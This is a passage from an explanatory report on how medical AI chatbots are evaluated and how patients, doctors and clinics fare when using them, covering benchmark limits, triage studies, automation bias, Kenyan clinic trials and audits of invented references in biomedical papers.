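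The experiment shows that MedQA scores depend on the familiar answer being among the options, but it is less clear that the difference comes from a lack of reasoning. To choose "none", a model must confidently reject three options, while the original question only requires it to find the best of four. Bedi and colleagues did not test doctors, who might also lose points on the modified questions. DeepSeek-R1 still got 84% right without the familiar answers, which would be hard to do by pattern matching alone. R1 and o3-mini, the only models tested that were trained to reason at length before answering, lost the least.

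Most leading models now reason in this way, so the drop may well be smaller today, but no one seems to have published a repeat on models from late 2026. The nearest evidence is mixed. The newer models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested still depended heavily on the options. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on 30 medical tests and found that shuffling the options, or adding one more wrong option, could still lower scores. Scores fell more for small models than for large ones. Among the leading models, Grok 4 was unusually sensitive to the order of the options. On one small test, its score varied by 11 points when the researchers shuffled the options and by only 2 when they repeated the test in the same order.

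### Patients who leave things out

The MedQA question includes a full set of test results for the man. Somebody with the same infection who asks a chatbot at home has no urine culture and may not mention Cancun. To reach the right answer, the chatbot would have to ask about other partners and recommend a test, but MedQA gives no credit for asking. Freyer and colleagues make the same point about their own results. Their test is based on the assumption that each question contains enough information to choose an answer, while a real patient's records may not.

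Researchers at the hospital group Mass General Brigham tested this stage of the work by giving 21 models 29 standard cases in instalments. Medical students marked the answers at each stage, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. Technology Networks' *AI remains lacking in clinical reasoning abilities* reports that every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once it had all the relevant information. They all did poorly at the earlier steps, such as listing the conditions that could explain the first symptoms, which is when most people consult a chatbot. The models date from 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better. But the models did well and poorly on the same cases, so a weakness in medical knowledge does not explain the difference. Nananukul and Kejriwal also cite an earlier experiment that turned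 MedQA cases into step-by-step consultations, in which diagnostic accuracy could fall to less than a tenth of the original score.

### Right answers without good reasons

A model earns the same point for a correct answer on MedQA whether it reasoned correctly, guessed or cited an invented study to support its choice. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* warns that a model may reach the right diagnosis without evidence from clinical guidelines and without considering the alternatives. Readers need that evidence to verify the answer.

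BioASQ scores sources separately from answers, so a system gets credit for a correct "yes" whether or not it has found a paper that supports it. In 2026 the best systems scored at least 0.93 on yes-or-no questions without any help from the experts. The best scores for finding documents were only 0.21 to 0.28, where 1 would mean ranking all the experts' documents above everything else. The experts may still add to their list of correct documents, which would raise those scores.

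Users also cannot tell from a test score which answers are wrong. Freyer and colleagues examined decision models as a possible remedy. These models choose an option and attach a probability to it instead of writing text. The model JEV gave 877 of its answers a probability of at least 90%, and 15 of these were wrong. Solar Decide Flash did the same for 752 answers, of which 96 were wrong. Users of Solar Decide Flash would have to check even these high-probability answers, unless they could tolerate errors in about one in eight.

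### Conversations instead of exams

Exam questions are still useful because every model answers the same ones, anyone can repeat the test, and the answer key leaves fairly little to argue about. A model that can't pick chlamydia out of four options is unlikely to recognise it in a patient's own description, so a low score is a good reason not to use a model. Freyer and colleagues accept MedQA as a baseline. Nananukul and Kejriwal would keep such tests but hide the options, accept every defensible answer, and regularly add new questions that developers have not seen. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedEvalArena, a test that researchers can regenerate so that memorising old questions doesn't help a model.

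OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* defines progress as giving answers that are accurate, understandable and show judgement, which includes recognising when more context is needed, explaining uncertainty and telling people when to seek care. OpenAI's HealthBench test rewards these qualities. On a chart that OpenAI published in 2025, GPT-4o, then widely used, scored 32% on HealthBench and the reasoning model o3 scored 59.8%. GPT-4o scored zero on the hardest conversations. OpenAI reported that o3 and GPT-4.1 also outscored replies written by doctors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

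A 2026 version, HealthBench Professional, covers questions that clinicians ask. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that the product, running on GPT-5.4, scored 59.0, while doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 on its own scored 48.1, so what the product added to the model accounted for more than two-thirds of the lead over doctors. By July, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 60.5, according to LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional*. Like Vals AI's scores, these measure points earned, not the share of correct answers.

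HealthBench largely addresses the objection about answer options, because a model has to write its own answer. It partly addresses the one about incomplete cases, because doctors can reward a reply for asking for missing information and penalise a dangerous one. Memorisation remains possible because OpenAI has published the test.

The comparison with doctors is weaker. A checklist rewards replies that mention many things, and chatbots write longer replies than busy doctors do. The lawyers in Vals AI's comparison lost points to chatbots for the same reason. LLM Reference now lists scores that correct for length, which suggests that the problem is real. OpenAI also designed the test, sells the highest-scoring product and made GPT-4.1, the model that grades the replies. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agrees with doctors about as often as doctors agree with each other. This supports using the model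 as a grader, but it also shows that doctors often disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion.

HealthBench is also limited by its format, because each conversation stops after the model's reply. A reply that asks for the child's weight earns the points, but the test doesn't show whether a parent would answer, misread the syringe or decide to leave the fever until morning. Warner and colleagues, who include HealthBench in their collection, caution that performance on such tests is not the same as clinical competence. Researchers have to give real users the chatbot and follow what they do to find out whether they end up with the right dose or diagnosis.

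## What happens when patients and doctors act on chatbot answers

In experiments, people who consult a chatbot about a medical problem have rarely done better than the chatbot alone, and often much worse. In a large trial with the general public, chatbot users chose the right kind of care no more often than people who relied on a search engine or their own knowledge. Doctors benefit more, but they also give up correct answers when a model's advice is wrong. Some of the most encouraging results come from Kenyan clinics, where a language model checks what clinicians have written. These checks have reduced clinicians' errors, but researchers have not been able to show that patients recover better.

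### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

Between August and October 2024, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine that they had fallen ill at home (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. Each described symptoms, medical history and everyday life, including irrelevant details. Participants had to choose one of five kinds of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right care for each, and four others had listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

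The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups and collected 600 answers from each. Three groups used a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before answering. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most chose a search engine or a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site.

Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table compares how the models did alone with what they told participants, in percent of cases:

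| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right care, alone | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| Named a relevant condition, alone | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Named a relevant condition, in conversation | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right care about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of chatbot users named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

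The models named a relevant condition less often in conversation than on their own, largely because participants had not given them enough information. Participants then left many of the correct suggestions out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, barely better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

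The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of these. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited what the model could answer. The models also made errors. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the chatbot recommended an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number to a participant in Britain.

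The gap between models and users is probably smaller than the figures for naming conditions suggest. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, which favours longer answers, and participants named few conditions. The choice of care matters more to a patient, and the models alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time on average. Someone who told GPT-4o everything and followed its advice exactly would still have chosen the wrong care about one time in three.

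Participants were not ill, and they earned £2.25 for taking part. Real patients may try harder, but they may also be frightened or in pain. The models are now old, and Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical tests but doubt that this will necessarily help users. In their study, a model could score above 80% on licensing exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. Simulated patients, played by a language model, did not predict the participants' results well either. They did better than real people and often had difficulty with different scenarios.

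Kohane asks for AI to be compared with the help people can get today. The control group provides that comparison, and the chatbots offered no advantage. But people in Britain can read a free and reliable NHS website in their own language. The result might be different where the alternative is a relative's guess, as it was for Ayrin Santoso's mother.

### How urgent is it?

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested without human users how well ChatGPT Health judges how urgently someone needs care. ChatGPT Health is the product that changed Robert Wachter's mind about chatbots for patients. The researchers wrote 30 cases in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. They varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or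 family played the symptoms down, which produced 960 prompts. For each one, ChatGPT Health had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department.

ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of clear emergencies in 33 of 64 answers (51.6%), each time advising a visit within 24 to 48 hours. It also overrated the urgency of 64.8% of the cases that people could have managed at home, but never sent any of these to the emergency department.

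The 64 answers covered only two emergencies, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one version, a 36-year-old man was still wheezing after using his rescue inhaler four times. ChatGPT Health identified a rising carbon dioxide level as an early sign that he was not breathing well enough, but then cited the fact that he was "still speaking in full sentences". In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, it recommended the emergency department for every patient. The study is therefore good evidence of a weakness with emergencies that develop gradually, but does not show that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies.

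Its crisis banner, which links to a suicide hotline, was also unreliable. The banner appeared in all 16 answers to a young man who reported suicidal thoughts and had a method in mind, but in none when Ramaswamy and colleagues added normal laboratory results to the same message. The results had no bearing on the danger, and someone in his position could not have guessed that mentioning them would matter.

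OpenAI welcomed the research but said it did not reflect how people usually use ChatGPT Health, according to Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study*. The product is designed for conversations in which people add context through follow-up questions, while the researchers asked for a single answer to a single message. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reports that OpenAI also dismissed Bean and colleagues' results as coming from an older version and said it had since corrected some of the problems. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their test was, if anything, too easy, because real users describe their symptoms less completely than a doctor writing a test case does.

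In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested part of OpenAI's objection. They gave the plain version of all 60 cases to six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With the original instructions, the models underrated the urgency in 8 of 48 answers to the emergency cases (17%), and all eight errors were about asthma. The rate rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's own words and let the models answer freely, but it was 21% when they kept the patient's words and asked for a single letter.

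The rise to 50%, which seems to contradict OpenAI, depends on how the researchers scored the answers. Every free-text answer scored as underrating the urgency told the patient to seek care the same day. The researchers counted this as "within 24 to 48 hours" because it was not "now". 60% of the free-text answers also made more urgent care depend on something the patient was asked to check or report. A doctor on the telephone might do the same, but same-day care could still be too late for a man whose inhaler has failed four times.

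Fraile Navarro and colleagues show that the 52% figure is unstable, but they could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in Australia, where they work. They also sent only single messages, so it is unknown whether follow-up questions would have corrected the errors. Participants in Bean and colleagues' study could exchange as many messages as they liked, but many never supplied the missing facts.

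Newer models are better at recognising urgent cases but still miss some. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a test on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 underrated the urgency in 4 of 50 high-risk answers (8%), Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 (16%) and Grok 4.1 in 11 (22%). The exact rates are uncertain with so few cases, but the choice of chatbot matters.

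A chatbot's stated confidence is little help in spotting such errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), researchers asked each chatbot to give advice and rate its confidence. The chatbots reported high confidence in nearly 96% of their answers, including all 23 that underrated an emergency. One participant in Bean and colleagues' study explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

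The physician Sumant Ranji reviewed both *Nature Medicine* studies in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, and believes that clinicians are currently better than chatbots at real triage. He may be right, but neither study can confirm it, because the only doctors involved helped write the cases or the answer key.

### Doctors with a chatbot at hand

An early trial found little sign that doctors make better use of a chatbot, despite having training that the public lacks. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave written cases to doctors who had access to GPT-4 and to others who had only conventional resources. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors with GPT-4 scored 76%, the others 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. The two-point difference between the groups of doctors could easily be due to chance.

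GPT-4 received complete cases that someone else had written up, so it did not have to examine anyone or decide what to ask. Many of the doctors may also have used it badly, for instance by typing in a short question, as they would with a search engine, instead of the whole case. This is a simpler explanation of the result than the idea that doctors get in the way of AI, which the result is often cited to prove.

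Later trials had more favourable results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2025 trial in which doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care than doctors without it, but took longer. Everett and colleagues suspected that the problem was how doctors and the model worked together. For *From Tool to Teammate*, they built a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate on a diagnosis. It gave its opinion before the doctor in one group and after the doctor in another. Both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources. Neither trial showed that doctors working with the model outperformed the model alone.

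In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, researchers showed doctors a language model's lists of possible diagnoses for patients with rare blood diseases. The lists helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and the benefit was much smaller when the lists were biased.

### When the advice is wrong

Average scores can hide cases in which good doctors follow incorrect advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite other evidence that it is wrong. Researchers can measure it by planting errors in the advice and counting how many people accept them.

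*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest experiment of this kind, though it did not involve a language model. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to win the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

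An error rate of 12 in 40 is high, and nobody's treatment depended on the answers, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a hospital. But the radiologists could see the image and had the skill to read it, and most still followed wrong suggestions. According to *AI Consilium*, Jabbour and colleagues found that biased AI recommendations also made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and that showing a visual explanation of each recommendation did not solve the problem.

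People leave wrong AI suggestions uncorrected partly because correcting them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. A busy doctor who must read three papers to reject a suggestion is in a similar position.

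Citations should make a chatbot's answers easier to check. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of CORA, a retrieval tool the team built for skin diseases, with 46 doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. CORA made some errors, none of which the researchers had planted. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

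In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of CORA's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. When CORA was right, believing that at least one source supported its answer raised the share of doctors who corrected their own mistakes from 34% to 77%.

These numbers are small. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign supportive citations at random, so the questions on which a wrong answer seemed well supported may have been harder. No group reconsidered its answers without seeing CORA's, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look. Still, the results suggest that doctors use citations to decide whom to believe, and that this fails when a real source seems to support a wrong answer, as a linked paper about the wrong patients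 could.

A better model would not necessarily do less harm through its errors. CORA's wrong advice led doctors to abandon a correct answer in 17 of those 48 cases. Suppose a better model made only half as many such errors, but all of them were as convincing as the ones with apparently supportive sources. Doctors would then abandon their correct answer in about 65% of these cases, or 16 of 24, which is almost as many as before. They would still benefit from the model's additional correct answers.

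### A second pair of eyes in Nairobi

Nearly all of these experiments used written cases. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) notes that fewer studies have tested language models with real patients' information or in realistic clinics. The largest body of such evidence covered here comes from Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, provide most of the care there and treat everyone from infants to the elderly.

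Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o and runs in the background. When a clinician finishes a part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the model reviews everything entered so far. A green mark means the model found no problems, and a yellow mark comes with advice that the clinician can ignore. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must read it before continuing but can overrule it. In one case, a red alert prompted a clinician to remove an antibiotic that the patient did not need.

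Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits in early 2025, after Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Independent doctors reviewed the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and that treatment errors occurred in about 49% of visits with the tool and 57% without it.

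During the first month, clinicians with the tool left about as many serious problems unresolved as colleagues who could not see the alerts. Penda then coached the clinicians, told them how they compared with others, and chose enthusiastic users to persuade their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the other group. Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts, which suggests that they learned from the alerts.

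The size of the benefit is uncertain. The reviewing doctors saw only the written record, so better notes could have made the same care look better. Two doctors reading the same record agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than chance would predict. OpenAI, whose model Penda used, funded the study, selected the reviewers and employed seven of the 18 authors. Most importantly, patients did not clearly fare better. Eight days later, 3.8% of those treated with the tool and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

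Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues looked for an effect on patients in a later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They enrolled 9,691 patients at Penda's clinics between April and July 2025, again assigned clinicians at random, and had experts judge whether treatment failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, and after adjusting for this and for differences between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. Neither difference was statistically significant. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool to one more.

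Treatment failed so rarely in either group that a modest benefit would have been hard to detect. Most people who visit a clinic with a minor infection recover even if the treatment is imperfect. Agweyu and colleagues cite calculations that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare outcomes, such as deaths and hospital stays. They found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the records, and slightly lower spending on antibiotics. The tool caused no serious harm that they could find, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

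Clinicians at Penda usually did not follow the tool's advice in full, so automation bias was not the main problem. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them to be at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 72% of cases. Since most of the advice was good, many of these unjustified responses were probably failures to follow it. Unlike in the earlier study, the researchers added no incentives for clinicians to use the tool.

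Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a Penda clinician, credits AI Consult with helping her notice a child's condition that she would have missed "on any other day". She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis. The case shows that the tool can prompt a clinician to catch something serious, but not how often this happens or how often an alert misleads a clinician. Similarly, one patient harmed by a chatbot's advice would prove that such harm is possible without showing how common it is.

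### Who had the facts, and who spoke first

The studies differ in more than their results. They gave different people the job of describing the case and of catching the model's errors:

| Study | Who described the case to the model | When the model gave advice | Who could catch its errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | An untrained user | Before the user decided | The same user |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Doctors, in writing | Immediately | Nobody |
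| Goh and colleagues | A doctor working from a written case | When the doctor asked | The doctor |
| Chanda and colleagues | Researchers, in an exam question | After the doctor's first answer | The doctor, with sources |
| Korom and colleagues; Agweyu and colleagues | A clinician who had seen the patient | After each entry in the record | The clinician |

AI Consult has an advantage over a chatbot used at home because a clinician has already questioned and examined the patient and written down the findings. The model does not have to ask about symptoms that a patient might not know to mention. If it is wrong, the clinician can go back to the patient. The parent with a feverish child has to supply the facts and judge the answer alone.

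There is only weak evidence that doctors are harder to mislead if they decide before seeing a model's advice. Everett and colleagues found that doctors improved whether they saw the model's answer before or after giving their own. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors wrote down their answers before seeing CORA's and still abandoned many correct ones. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also reported signs of overreliance, among doctors who received the model's suggestions while still questioning the patient. Deciding first does give doctors something to compare with the advice, and it lets a hospital record what the advice changed.

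Chatbot answers may both help and harm the least experienced doctors most. Less experienced doctors benefited most from correct suggestions about blood diseases, and inexperienced radiologists lost the most accuracy to wrong suggestions about mammograms. A hospital that gives a model to its junior doctors therefore needs to know how often the model is wrong on their cases, which it can't learn from an average score across all doctors.

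None of the trials with patients or clinicians used the strongest models of late 2026. CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout during the test with doctors, and both Penda studies used GPT-4o. Stronger models will probably give better advice, and the test on breathing problems suggests that some already miss fewer urgent cases. Stronger models may also ask better questions, which would address the first of the two losses in Bean and colleagues' study. The second occurred after the model had named the right condition, and no one seems to have repeated the experiment with a current model to see whether people now recognise the right condition when the model names it.

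## Do authors, reviewers and editors catch invented references?

Looking up a reference is much easier than checking a diagnosis, and a scientific article's authors, reviewers and editor could all do it. Invented references still get past all of them. They make up between one in 8,000 and one in 400 references in recent biomedical papers, depending on how researchers count them, and every audit that compares different years has found a steep rise.

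### Two audits and a twentyfold gap

In an audit published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues examined nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. The papers came from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, and appeared between January 2023 and mid-February 2026. They contained 125.6 million references. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), the researchers checked only the 97.1 million with a PubMed identifier, an article's number in the PubMed index.

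CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how researchers searched for invented references. A program fetched the record behind each identifier and compared it with the reference as printed. If the two did not match, the program filtered out false alarms and then searched for the title in PubMed, Google Scholar and two other databases. The researchers counted a reference as invented if its title appeared in none of them, and otherwise as an ordinary error. They found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one. By 2025 the share had risen to one in 458, and by early 2026 to one in 277.

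The other large audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, produced the estimate of 146,932 invented references in 2025. Yin and colleagues took 111 million references from a sample of PubMed Central and from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mostly social sciences and law). They searched for each title in two large databases, used a language model to remove entries that were not academic references, and looked for the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

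Some real titles have no match because the work is obscure or the software misreads the title. Yin and colleagues used the share of unmatched titles before ChatGPT as a baseline and attributed any later excess to language models. If 1.0% of titles had no match in 2022 and 1.3% had none in 2025, they would estimate that 0.3% of references in 2025 were invented, without identifying which ones. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.21% in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN.

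For PubMed Central, the two audits' rates of invented references differ by a factor of about 20. Topaz and colleagues' figures for late 2025 imply roughly one invented reference in 7,700, while Yin and colleagues' rate of 0.27% is one in 370. Yin and colleagues estimate that the archive gained 8,140 invented references in August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years.

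Most of the gap probably arises because Topaz and colleagues checked only references with PubMed identifiers. Every identifier belongs to a real article, so they could detect an invented reference only if it had been given another article's identifier by mistake, for instance by a publisher's software that matched it to a similar article. They left out 28.5 million references without identifiers, which probably include most of the invented ones. A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) searched for references that list both a "Doe J" and a "Smith J" as authors, and reported finding more than 300 suspicious articles. One of them, in a materials science journal outside PubMed, had at least nine invented references.

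Topaz and colleagues estimated that 91% of the references they flagged were truly invented. They did not estimate how many invented references they missed. Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the findings were serious but that many details of the method were missing.

Yin and colleagues' method is more likely to overcount invented references. Anything that has made titles harder to match since 2022 adds to their estimate, including badly reworded titles of real papers and more frequent citation of material that databases do not cover. These changes probably do not explain most of the rise, because arXiv papers whose abstracts showed stronger signs of AI-assisted writing also had more unmatched references. The 2025 total is partly a projection because the data end in August.

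Yin and colleagues' method also misses some invented references because it accepts a title as real if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it. The nonexistent paper attributed to Williamson and Piattoeva has 43 citations, so it would probably have passed. Neither audit looked for unsupported citations.

In both audits, the steepest rise starts in mid-2024, well over a year after ChatGPT's release. Topaz and colleagues point to the 100 to 200 days a journal takes to publish a paper, but that is too short to explain the whole lag, and preprint servers don't have this delay. Yin and colleagues suggest that authors first used chatbots for wording and only later for finding and citing literature.

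### Smaller audits, checked by hand

Three smaller audits support the higher estimates. For *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), journalists at *Nature* worked with Grounded AI, a company that sells a reference checker. Its software ranked more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious their references looked. The journalists checked the top 100 by hand and found that 65 cited at least one work that did not seem to exist. If the rate of 65 in the more than 4,000 ranked publications held for all scholarly publications that year, more than 110,000 would be affected. The true rate is probably higher, because the journalists did not check the other publications and the sample came from five large publishers, which have more resources for checking than small ones.

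*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) audited all 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language processing, the field that produced language models. It found invented references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) compared the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four supercomputing conferences. It found no invented references in 2021 and 38 in 2025, spread over 13 papers. All four conferences required authors to disclose their use of AI, but none acknowledged using it for citations.

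| Audit | Publications from 2025 | Share with an invented reference |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical papers | 0.2% |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers, all subjects | At least 1.6% |
| Sakai and colleagues | Language processing conferences | 2.6% |
| Bienz and colleagues | Supercomputing conferences | 3.7% |

The two conference audits also count some badly corrupted references to real papers, such as those with a reworded title, so their rates are not strictly comparable with the others. Computer scientists were also early to use chatbots for writing.

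None of these audits covers papers published after February 2026, so they cannot show whether stronger models have begun to reduce the number of invented references. Bienz and colleagues tried and failed to make ChatGPT 5 invent a complete reference, and they expect such references to disappear. On 28 November, the headline of Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". Invented references already in print will remain unless publishers remove them.

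### Who cites them, and who gets the credit

In Topaz and colleagues' audit, 91% of the papers with invented references had only one or two. Yin and colleagues likewise found that most of the growth came from papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match. Many authors apparently add a chatbot's suggestions, most of them real, to their reference lists without looking each one up.

A few papers contain many more invented references. Topaz and colleagues describe a 2025 article on surgical techniques for diverting urine, in which 18 of the 30 references they checked were invented. Each invented reference fitted the narrow subject and named real urologists. They also found that two authors had published 11 papers together in one surgical journal, with 15 invented references on subjects from gene editing to gut bacteria. This looks like the work of a paper mill, a business that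 sells fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts.

Papers with invented references tend to come from small teams and less experienced researchers. Yin and colleagues counted how many papers the last-named author, often the senior one, had published before 2023. Last-named authors who cited invented works had published 27% fewer papers in PubMed Central and 73% fewer in SSRN than those on similar papers. People new to a field may use chatbots more, and they are less likely to notice that a title is unfamiliar. A small team also has fewer people to read the reference list.

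Experienced editors do not always catch invented references, however. In May 2026 the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial on academic freedom by its two editors and deputy editor. Retraction Watch reported in *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal's editors for fake references* (2026) that at least nine of the editorial's 31 references were to nonexistent articles or had the wrong journal or authors, and that the publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted it on 12 November because the editors could not explain the errors.

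When invented references name real people, those people tend to be already prominent. On arXiv, they had published 69% more papers than the people named in comparable real references. The real references in papers containing invented ones also tended to name well-known authors. Yin and colleagues suspect that chatbots are shifting credit towards prominent authors across the literature, which would affect far more references than invention does.

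In the *Lancet* audit, review articles had a 57% higher rate of invented references than other papers. Doctors and the writers of treatment guidelines often read reviews instead of the original studies, so an invented trial could do more damage in a review. Topaz says in Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) that some of the invented references already appear in systematic reviews that inform care. The audit did not trace any change in treatment to an invented reference.

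### What gets past the checks

ArXiv's moderators screen manuscripts before posting them but do not systematically check reference lists. Yin and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were invented, several times the rate in accepted ones. The moderators were probably rejecting poor manuscripts for other reasons. But because arXiv accepts many more manuscripts than it rejects, an estimated 78.8% of all invented references passed the screening.

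Yin and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions. They estimate that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. The comparison leaves out manuscripts that no journal published, including any that editors rejected because of their references.

That may explain a more encouraging report from Grounded AI, whose chief executive told Naddaf and Quill that its software flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published papers. The journalists take this as a sign that publishers catch a large proportion of them. The company has an interest in showing that screening works, but both findings can be true, because editors may reject many bad manuscripts and still rarely correct the reference lists of those they accept.

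Higher-impact journals offer only limited protection against invented references. In PubMed Central, these references were most common in the tenth of journals with the least scientific impact and least common in the top tenth, with no consistent trend in between.

Reviewers have little reason to look up every reference. The papers that Sakai and colleagues studied averaged about 42 references. Checking them all at two minutes each would take almost an hour and a half, and a reviewer would find nothing invented in 97 papers out of 100. A quick search can also mislead. Bienz and colleagues traced one citation to a document on ResearchGate, a website where anyone can upload papers. The document had empty figures and used bulleted lists instead of paragraphs, and it was uploaded on the day of the conference's submission deadline.

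When Topaz and colleagues checked the papers with invented references in their *Lancet* audit, 98.4% had received no correction, retraction or other notice, Columbia Nursing reports. Many of the papers were only months old, and the publishers may not have known about the problem.

### A request to format references

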